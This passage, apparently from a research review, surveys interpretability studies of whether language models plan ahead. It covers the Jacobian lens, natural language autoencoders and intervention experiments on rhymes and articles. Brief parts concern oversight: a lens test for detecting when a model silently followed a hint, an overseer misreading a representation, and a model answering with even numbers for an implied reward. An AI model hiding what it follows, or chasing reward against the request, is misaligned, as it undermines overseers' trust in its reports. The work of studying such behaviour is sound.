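Channel i responds to direction bᵢ in the earlier state, has strength σᵢ and produces direction aᵢ in the final state. Two tokens with similar output rows, such as "fight" and "battle", have similar mixtures of these channels, so one may appear in a readout partly because the model is representing the other.

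Nanda's review gives an intuition for why the Jacobian lens differs from the tuned lens. A fitted predictor like the tuned lens learns to predict what the model usually ends up representing from a given state, including everything it computes in later layers. A Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that later computation.

The Jacobian lens measures what a hidden state contributes to later states more directly than a linear regression does. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of later states if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, but the proof treats the later states as a function of a single hidden state. In a transformer, they also depend on other positions, whose contents correlate with that state because all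 of them come from the same text. Those correlations can affect a regression's slope, while a Jacobian holds the other positions fixed at that layer.

The lens mostly measures effects on nearby output. Yan and colleagues calculated how strongly each position in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B affects each later one, and found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs consisted of the same position twice or two positions close together. Others included a key position that affected many later ones or was affected by many earlier ones. When they built the lens from only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the strongest effects, it recovered intermediate concepts better. A word seven tokens away can still appear in a readout, but the average is not particularly sensitive to that distance, and the readout does not show when the word is due.

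The passages used for the average were also already complete, so the Jacobian measures how a change at one position would alter the model's predictions at later positions if every word in between stayed the same. It does not measure how the change would alter a line the model was writing.

### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues found that what the lens could read changed with depth. They divided Sonnet 4.5 into an early "sensory" band, a middle "workspace" band from about layer 38 to layer 92 and a late "motor" band. The names come from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. The division rests partly on these measurements:

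| Measurement | Sensory | Workspace | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top lens tokens match the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Much more often |
| A few tokens stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
| The same top token recurs at nearby positions | About as often as by chance | Often | Less often |
| Share of the available dimensions that the lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

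Middle-layer readouts tend to contain ideas that persist over several tokens, and late readouts contain the word the model is about to write. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token was "orange" in a range of layers, then changed to "edly" in the last few.

All four measurements use the lens, so an empty early band might only mean that the lens fails there. Yan and colleagues found that its approximation errors in Qwen3-8B were larger in layers further from the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for the first boundary without using the lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state shifted smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38,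 it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something does change at that depth, but earlier layers may still contain words that the lens missed.

The end of the workspace is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues say that they chose it somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition of the difference between a workspace representation and a motor one. As a rule of thumb, they called an individual feature "motor" if the next token was among its ten most promoted tokens more than 10 per cent of the time where the feature was most active. By this rule, "say rabbit" is a motor feature. One non-motor feature is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and promotes the word "limit", although the model is usually not about to write it.

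Representations of the same word can also have different effects at different depths. In one experiment, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" from the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it from the early workspace layers hardly affected the first task, but in the second it made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often. The early representation apparently helped the model avoid the word in the second task, so an overseer who took it for the intended answer would have been wrong.

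### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for a planned rhyme. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night" and found "fight" in the readout at the start of the second line. The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight".

To change the rhyme, they exchanged "fight" for "light" inside the hidden states. If V is a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for these words, the exchange works like this:

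c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each vector in the state. If the amounts are 6 for "fight" and 1 for "light", swapping makes them 1 and 6 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. After the swap, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "morning light".

The word before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending, as one would expect from backward planning. Nanda's review treats this as evidence that the model both represents the final word and computes what should come before it. But the researchers made the swap at every position, so the example does not show that the plan was in place at the line break. Also, "light" and "morning" are related words, so simple association might explain some of the change.

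Another experiment offers better evidence that a readout can reflect more than the prompt's wording. The researchers described to the model a series of choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the outcome had made it happy or sad. They also told it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, so the prompt mentioned both strategies. At the end of the prompt, words related to repeating dominated the readout after a happy outcome, and words related to switching dominated after a sad one. When the researchers replaced the directions for either set of words with those for the other, the model's choice reversed. A memory of the prompt's wording would not explain why only the appropriate strategy was prominent, or why swapping the directions changed the answer.

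### Words already read and words still to come

Lists are a harder case. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and looked at the readout after each comma, counting a word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any time, mostly recent ones. In a single layer, one or two were present.

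When all the words belonged to one category, the readout contained nearly the whole list after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. After only "shark", it contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour removed most of the animals from the readout.

Suppose the model has read "shark" and "tiger", and the readout contains "shark", "tiger" and "whale". "Shark" may be a memory and "whale" a forecast of a later item, or the model may be representing the category of animals, which includes all three. Gurnee and colleagues prefer the category explanation, which accounts for why read and unread words appear together and why they disappear when the category changes. The researchers had written the list in advance, so the model could not have intended to put "whale" in it.

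The same problem can arise with rhymes. "Night", "fight" and "light" might all appear at a line break because the model is representing a family of rhyming words, and one of them may later match the end of the line. A match would be more informative if, across many poems, the chosen word stood out from other suitable rhymes before the model wrote it.

A word in the readout may also reflect only that earlier text mentioned it. In the copying task, when the researchers mentioned a concept without telling the model to think about it, the concept appeared in the readout on most trials, almost as often as when they told the model to concentrate on it. It almost never appeared when they didn't mention it. The readout can also include information that the model has retrieved but doesn't need. Nanda's review describes how a model given "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" at once, before the text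 shows whether a sport will come up.

### What the lens misses, and what outsiders have found

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it can't identify a word that spans several tokens. In one transcript, it showed "blackmail" only as "black". Many rhyme words have the same problem. A readout is also an unordered list, so it may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

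To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before the word would naturally appear. They averaged the hidden states at these points and found the direction that best separated them from the states before other words. The lens could detect long words such as "blackmail", but like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the final answer in early layers and missed the intermediate steps. It detects states that resemble those before a given word, and contexts that lead to the same word have many other things in common.

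The Jacobian lens may miss some preparation for later text. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with line breaks at a consistent width, which requires tracking the number of characters in a line. No numbers appeared in the readout while it did this, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model used information about length in both cases, but that information took a form the lens could read only when the model was asked about it. A planned word's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model has no plan.

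Nanda reviewed the paper at the invitation of Anthropic, where Gurnee and colleagues work. Nanda reproduced parts of the work on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found the evidence for intermediate steps convincing, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely report others. In Sonnet 4.5, exchanging an intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the final answer, which suggests that the model works out the intermediate concept first. This result was less clear on Qwen, where the two exchanges were about equally effective on some of the prompts Nanda examined. Nanda also concludes from the paper's comparisons that most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions, but Gurnee and colleagues describe the versions they tested, with and without later positions, as fairly consistent.

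*JLence* reimplements the method from its published description and runs it on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its average Jacobians agreed with direct numerical estimates to within 1 or 2 per cent. This confirms that others can compute the lens, but it doesn't confirm that the readouts mean what Gurnee and colleagues think they do.

A reader's comment on Nanda's review reports a test of that kind, with ground-truth labels, which used a lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, while a baseline that only weighted the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the lens did not clearly provide any information beyond what was in the text.

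The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical. As *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises his argument, the Jacobian adds too little to deserve special status, because Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure. Hoel also objects that they drew the boundaries between bands after the fact. Both points are fair, but they weaken the claim about a global workspace more than they weaken the readouts. In direct comparisons, the Jacobian lens recovered more of the expected intermediate words than the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt, with a substantial advantage on the poems.

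### Turning a hidden state into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe hidden states in ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor has only the explanation and tries to recover the hidden state. Training reduces the average squared error:

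L = E‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The researchers train the reconstructor by ordinary regression and reward the verbaliser for explanations that lower the reconstruction error. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than the average hidden state and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction still improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also added a penalty that kept the verbaliser's text readable.

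For these summaries, Opus 4.5 was instructed to read a passage and list the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbaliser therefore learned from the start to describe states in terms of expected text. In one explanation of a hidden state, it described the passage as "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit". This might describe a plan in the state, or the verbaliser might have guessed it from a representation of a carrot and a rhyme.

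Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this explanation by changing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used with an earlier model, and read the state at the line break after "grab it". They then rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into two hidden states. The researchers took the difference between them, Δ, and added it to the real state at the line break:

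h → h + α‖h‖ (Δ / ‖Δ‖)

α sets the strength of the change. With α at 0.5 or more, the model no longer ended the line in "rabbit" and most often ended it in "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers describe the steering as successful about half the time. Some of the other completions were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Steering the model only at the line break affected a word at the end of the next line, so the direction had an effect on later output. The result is weaker evidence that the model already had a plan in the form the explanation described. The edited explanation contained the word "mouse" many times, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that steering might just have promoted that word. "Mouse" also doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the model did not just replace one suitable ending with another.

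They also tried replacing the whole hidden state at the line break with a reconstruction from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planned rhyme. An autoencoder for one layer can miss a plan that is stored in another layer or spread over several positions.

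A second experiment avoided the problem of the repeated word. The system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number, but Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, which made odd answers more common. The edit did not add a number for the model to repeat, so the explanation had probably captured something about the expected reward. However, small changes in the prompt altered the model's behaviour, which the researchers could not reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

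### False claims about the preceding text

The explanations contain many false statements. For example, the explanations for the carrot couplet mention a header reading "Foolish poetry!" and a request to fix a poem, but the prompt contained neither. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations, and studied them by having another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the claims in explanations of ordinary passages against the text.

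General claims about a passage's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

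All of these checks test statements about text that the researchers could read, so they don't measure how often a statement about a plan is false. A verbaliser that can invent a previous sentence could also invent a future one, and checking whether the claim recurs across positions would not expose the error if each state contained the same clues. Because the verbaliser is a language model, it may infer a likely ending that the hidden state doesn't contain. Researchers also can't tell which part of the state led to a given claim.

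Anthropic's two methods sometimes give conflicting results. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian even before that word. Using the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues found no specifically Russian words at those positions. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", which supports the explanations. The lens may have missed a representation of the user's language because no single token expressed it, or because the researchers read only one layer.

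On the carrot couplet, an automated investigator did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the autoencoder. But the correct answers in that comparison came from the autoencoder study, so the agreement is not a fully independent check of either method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Chalnev independently developed a similar pair of models trained to describe and reconstruct hidden states, but this does not test the explanations of the rhyme. The training code and the autoencoders for several open models are public, so other groups can check whether explanations include the coming rhyme more often than a reader would guess it from the first line.

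## Testing a suspected plan by changing it

The text determines a model's hidden state, so an experimenter using only a probe cannot compare two states after the same text. The experimenter can create a second state by overwriting the one at the line break of a couplet while leaving the first line unchanged. If the second line then ends in a different word, the change in state must be responsible.

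In the notation of causal inference, do(h = a) means that the experimenter sets the state h to the value a. If X is the prefix and Y is the end of the next line, the experiment compares two distributions:

P(Y | X, do(h = a)) and P(Y | X, do(h = b))

If the distributions differ, the model uses something in the state, but it may be using a memory rather than a plan. A model that stored only the sound of "fright" would change its rhyme if an experimenter replaced that sound with another. Researchers therefore also check which later words the representation affects, including whether it affects the words before the rhyme.

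### A represented word and the words before it

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as a plan only if it passes a test of both forward and backward planning.

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called, so the early representation does not affect that word. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, so an early representation of "accountant" can affect that choice.

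Maar and colleagues make the backward condition measurable by requiring that the words in between make the later word more likely. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, work with single features. They say a feature encodes a future token if that token is among those the feature's direction promotes most. They subtract a multiple of this direction at an earlier position and let the model write the rest again. The feature counts as part of a plan if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the future token changes, and the future token disappears.

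"Austin" fails this test as well, because "is" would stay. In other cases the definitions give different results. Nainani and colleagues accept any change in the intermediate tokens, even if the original ones didn't prepare for the future token. But they don't classify a feature if the future token already appears in the prompt, since the model might only be attending to the earlier mention.

### Candidate endings in Claude 3.5 Haiku

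Lindsey and colleagues were the first to meet both conditions in a poem. They approximated part of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a separate network of 30 million features and traced the word "rabbit" in the carrot couplet back to features at the line break. Because they had traced the approximation, they checked the result by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the line from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit", which removed the comparison as well as the rabbit. The model had apparently used the comparison because it led to "rabbit". Tracing what produced the word "like" also supports this, since the "rabbit" features activated other features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a".

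"Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so the chosen word changed while the rhyme sound stayed the same. A changed memory of the first line would not explain this result. The experiment isolates the part of the state that represents more than the rhyme sound, and a plan would have to be in that part.

Lindsey and colleagues then varied the token at which they intervened, each time suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature from another poem. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They also added "green" or "rabbit" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time.

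Some of those lines set up their last word, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", but others barely do, such as "who tried to be helpful and green". One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal more than the word. Most of the first lines shown rhyme with neither "rabbit" nor "green", so the added feature overrode the rhyme instead of selecting another way to complete it.

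The position test covers a single poem, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Because Haiku and its feature dictionary are proprietary, later studies have had to look for the same mechanism in other models.

### Changing the rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their steering vectors covered 20 pairs of rhyme sounds. For each sound, they took 20 first lines not used to compute the vectors and had the model write a second line 50 times for each. They added the vector at one position and reported the layer and position where it worked best.

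In every model, steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. Steered lines used the new sound about as often as unsteered lines used the correct one, except in the models that rhymed worst.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a replacement word. If "And stood for years, enduring every" leads to "trick" even without the first line to rhyme with, the words before the rhyme must already point towards it. In all the models, the replacement word had the original rhyme sound more often than chance. After steered lines, the models returned to the sound they had been steered towards about as often as they returned to the original sound after ordinary lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models from 1 billion parameters up.

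These results may not be evidence of a plan, because steering at the last word changes the model's record of a word it has just read. If the vector makes "brick" resemble a word ending in "-ain", a model without a plan could write half of the next line, then retrieve the "-ain" rhyme from that record and make the rest of the line lead to "rain".

Their own analysis of Gemma2 9B partly fits this description. After a first line about a house of reddish brick, the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering towards "-ain", this time at the line break, changed the ending to "sun and rain". The difference between the scores of "sun" and "every" rose from −2.6 to 5.48. When Maar and colleagues copied only the outputs of two attention heads from the steered run, it rose to 4.61:

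(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

In three other couplets, the two heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect. Throughout the second line, the heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they affect the prediction mainly at a few positions, usually near the end.

Steering at the line break left the last word itself unchanged and had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Even there, the vector changed a rhyme sound, which could be remembered or planned. Maar and colleagues also ran a small experiment on these two models that separates the sound from the word. They used a first line ending in "tight" and steered between "night" and "light", which both rhyme with it, using vectors from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B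 and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

These effects are smaller than those of steering between sounds, but they are better evidence that the model represents a future word, because a memory of "-ight" would not make either ending more likely than the other. The vectors may also contain information about the topic of the first lines, since a line that makes "night" almost inevitable is probably about darkness.

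### "Accountant" before "an"

Planning is easier to demonstrate when the planned word is only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects that each called for "a" or "an" followed by a noun. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time.

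At the word "is", features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", activated features that promote "an". Setting the noun features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases the model had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", the model's default. Strengthening randomly chosen features did not help.

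The direction for "accountant" might directly promote "an" in the output. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the model's other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it normally passes through those other features.

Models do not always use this mechanism where it would help them produce correct grammar. The Qwen3 models had few features for upcoming Spanish nouns, whose gender decides between "el" and "la", and changing those features had little effect. The effect was larger in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, somewhat as English uses "loaves" to count bread. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the upcoming noun with those for another in ten sentences, the measure word changed to match in 20 per cent of cases in the weakest model and 52 per cent in the strongest.

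Maar and colleagues found a similar effect when they steered models at the end of a question. Pushing the answer from "eye" towards "heart" made all 23 models write "a" more often and "an" less often. But the vector might change only the article directly, and the answer might then change to fit it, since "a eye" would be ungrammatical. They checked this with a question about seven keys, four of them lost. Steering made Gemma3 27B begin its answer "Now there is" 93 per cent of the time and give the number as "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they wrote "is" into the answer without steering, the model never continued with "1". The vector had therefore changed the represented number as well as the verb. However, steering had an unusually large effect on this question. Across all the questions with the answer 3, it produced "1" only 9 per cent of the time.

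Couplets require planning further ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in them. They collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen3 models write the second. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, whereas they ordinarily rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. The words before the rhyme in the second line also changed, and in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models they changed more than random sampling would explain.

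The changed words did not help the model reach the new rhyme, though. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and the steered lines, then had the steered model complete both sets. It reached the new rhyme equally often from each. Without steering, the model completed nearly 60 per cent of the steered lines with the old rhyme. A representation can therefore change the words before a rhyme without those words making the rhyme more likely.

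A few circuits in the larger models looked more like plans for short phrases. One contained a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in the middle of children's stories, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". For the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and had wording adapted to that word.

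### Looking back at the rhyme, or carrying it forward

Ma and Rui used both decoding and intervention on the same models, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word of a couplet from states at different positions. To show that ordinary predictability does not explain early decoding of the rhyme, they trained similar probes on general text. Those probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies when predicting a token eight places ahead. The probe at the line break in couplets did far better, though the rhyme word was also eight tokens away on average.

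They then compared the line break with the first token of the second line. If information about the rhyme merely accumulated with the text, the later position should do at least as well, but the line break did clearly better in the largest model of each family. The gap was indistinguishable from zero in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but in Gemma-3 it grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. On this evidence alone, all three large models appear to prepare a rhyme before they begin the line.

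For the patching experiment, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "grief" and "pain". They patched one position at a time and sampled the second line 20 times per pair. The table shows how often the second line took the rhyme of the copied state when they patched every layer at each position.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
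| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Changing the state at the line break changes the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can predict the rhyme from that state, but swapping the state has almost no effect on the rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line works well in the early layers but stops working around layer 30. Patching the line break begins to work at about the same layer and is most effective at layer 33, where it redirects 63 per cent of lines (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). Patching the comma between them has almost no effect at any layer, so the information does not spread to every later token. Steering vectors gave the same pattern, with 85 to 95 per cent success at the line break between layers 30 and 40.

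To find out how the information reaches the line break, Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how strongly each one attends from the line break to the last word. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect. Replacing the top three together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five redirected 46 per cent of the lines.

Those outputs could contain information from elsewhere in the other couplet, so Ma and Rui also isolated the path from the last word. In a first run, they replaced only the state at the last word and recorded each head's output at the line break. In a second run, they left the last word unchanged and inserted only the recorded outputs of the five heads. This redirected 57 per cent of the lines, which was 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads and the MLPs had no effect.

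When writing the second line of a couplet, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B use attention to retrieve the last word of the first line when a rhyme is due, much as a person might glance back at it. They therefore need no representation of the ending until late in the second line. Gemma-3-27B copies the information needed for the rhyme to the line break and uses that copy afterwards, so a representation that will determine the ending is in place before the second line starts.

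The copied information may still be a memory of the first line. All five pairs of first lines differed in rhyme sound, and the path experiment shows that the information comes from the last word. The five heads could therefore be passing on "-ight" as a constraint on the next line, without any choice between "night" and "light". The copied sound already determines part of the future text, but carrying a chosen word forward would require more. Maar and colleagues' experiment steering Gemma3 27B between those two words suggests that something more specific than a sound can act from this position, though the reservation about topic still applies.

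### Small models that improvise

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of the model's features met their definition of planning. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, and suppressing them did not change the rest of the line. They conclude that the model improvises, combining the sound of "grab it" with the theme of compulsion at the last moment.

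The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Researchers classified 13 of the 60 short problems it solved as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not label the rest. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in this programming language. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" in that rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

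Another case is less convincing. For a formula containing (n + 2), the earliest feature that passed the test was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. The model could hardly have worked out the formula by then. Subtracting the feature may have disrupted how the model processed the task description, so that it wrote a different program with no need for a "2".

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the position test done on Haiku in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, adding a feature for another word worked best at the final token or, in one case, the token before it. The probability of that word reached 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. Adding the feature at the line break had no effect.

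Randomly chosen features also tended to have the most influence at the final token, though their influence was far weaker. An added direction has the shortest route to the output from that token. A peak in a position test can therefore show where steering is easiest, which is not necessarily where the model chose the word.

Jacopin then steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the added word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme six words later did not change. Jacopin had selected features by the words they promote, so these were features for producing a word immediately, whereas a feature for a planned word would have to take effect later. To avoid depending on features, Jacopin replaced the entire state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem with another rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines,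 compared with 4 without the patch.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Intervention | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features at the line break | Ending and earlier words change |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Rhyme vectors | Last word works in all, line break mainly in two |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for nouns and rhyme sounds | "An" depends on the noun, couplets show little preparation |
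| Ma and Rui | Three families, 0.6B to 70B | Whole states and attention heads | Line break works only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressed features | Improvised couplet, some planning in code |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Added features and whole states | Line break has no effect on the rhyme |

Much of the disagreement is about what to call planning. Maar and colleagues find planning in every model because they count an effect at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui see the same effect in most of their models but call it conditioning on the rhyme word. In both studies, Gemma3 27B responds strongly at the line break, while the Qwen3 and Llama models hardly respond. The line break is a better place than the last word to test whether a model is representing the past or an intended future.

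The conflicting results on backward planning come partly from different tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking for a new last word, so even a slight leaning towards a rhyme in the second line could show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so the model could still get the original rhyme from it. The second line can contain some preparation for its ending and still have less influence on the last word than the rhyme in the first line. The test without the first line also has a weakness, because the model will often end a second line about darkness with "night" based on topic alone.

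The size of an effect matters too. Hanna and Ameisen regard a change of rhyme in 40 per cent of cases as successful forward planning, given that the models rhyme only 60 per cent of the time. Under Nainani and colleagues' definition, the result is yes or no, depending on whether the future token disappears at some strength of suppression.

Larger models plan more in several of these studies, which might explain why Haiku and Gemma-2-2B handle the carrot couplet differently. But size can't explain everything, since the line break matters in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama-3.1-70B. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training causes this difference.

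### Memories in a patch and plans made by steering

Replacing a whole hidden state changes everything it represents, so the result can't show that the planned word caused the change in output. Suppose the state at the line break contains the sound "-ight", a mood of fear and the planned word "night". A state from another couplet might contain "-ain", a mood of grief and the planned word "rain". If the patched model ends its line in "rain", any of the three could be responsible. A model with only the sound and the mood, and no planned word, would also produce "rain".

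A more informative pair of couplets would end in different words with the same rhyme sound, such as "night" and "light" after "tight". The sound could then not explain a change, and matching the topic would rule out another explanation. Changing single features is a narrower intervention, so the switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence of a plan than a switch between rhyme families. Even so, the "green" feature in Haiku is not specific to plans, since it is also active on the word "green" in ordinary text.

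An intervention can also create a plan that wasn't there. When researchers add the "green" feature at the line break and Haiku ends the next line in "green", they show that a representation there can control the ending, but not that Haiku would have formed one without the intervention. Ma and Rui acknowledge the same gap for Gemma-3-27B, where the information at the line break might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts it. This weakness is more obvious in the autoencoder experiment that made a model rhyme "grab it" with "mouse".

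Removing a representation that the model formed by itself is a better test of whether it normally matters than adding one. Lindsey and colleagues removed a representation of "rabbit", and Hanna and Ameisen removed one of "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen also show that adding a representation can mislead. When they strengthened noun features in unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The added feature produced the word without the preparation that normally goes with it.

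Strong interventions can also mislead, because pushing a model's state far outside its normal range may produce broken text, and the expected word can then disappear even if the model had not planned it. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied rhyme features by seven, and the best strength in Jacopin's experiments varied from 1 to 25 between models and feature dictionaries. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed a feature for a minus sign, the sign disappeared but the program turned into nonsense, so they refused to count it as a plan. Testing random directions of the same size helps to detect such damage, as does checking that the output still makes sense.

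### Plans that survive an intervention

A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because a model may have a second route to the same word. Maar and colleagues tested this in Gemma3 27B by preventing later positions from attending to selected tokens. The model could no longer rhyme well when they blocked both the last word of the first line and the line break. It still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme when they blocked only one of these, although the test of preparation gave its highest score when they blocked neither.

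An experimenter who blocked only the line break might have concluded that it played no part, even though Ma and Rui could redirect most rhymes by intervening there. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the five attention heads, since patching them one at a time revealed nothing.

These cases weaken the negative results for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but not by much. Patching the line break left the last word of the first line unchanged, so attention to that word could have overridden a planned rhyme stored at the line break. An experimenter could test this by patching the line break while also blocking attention from the second line to that word. If the second line then took the rhyme of the patched state, the line break would hold a usable copy of the rhyme that the model normally doesn't use. If the model stopped rhyming, the information the probes found at the line break would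 be a trace of the first line that the model doesn't use to write the second.

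## Tracing forward-looking features to the training signal

Interventions can show which representations a trained model uses, but not why it learned to compute them. A hidden state at a line break may contain a rhyme sound because the sound helps predict the next word, or because training favoured states that would be useful at the end of the next line. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by tracing the training signal that shaped the feature.

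### How a later word changes an earlier computation

A language model first learns by predicting text that already exists, most of it written by people. At each position i, its loss is high if it gave the correct next token a low probability:

L_i = −log p(x_{i+1} | x_1, …, x_i)

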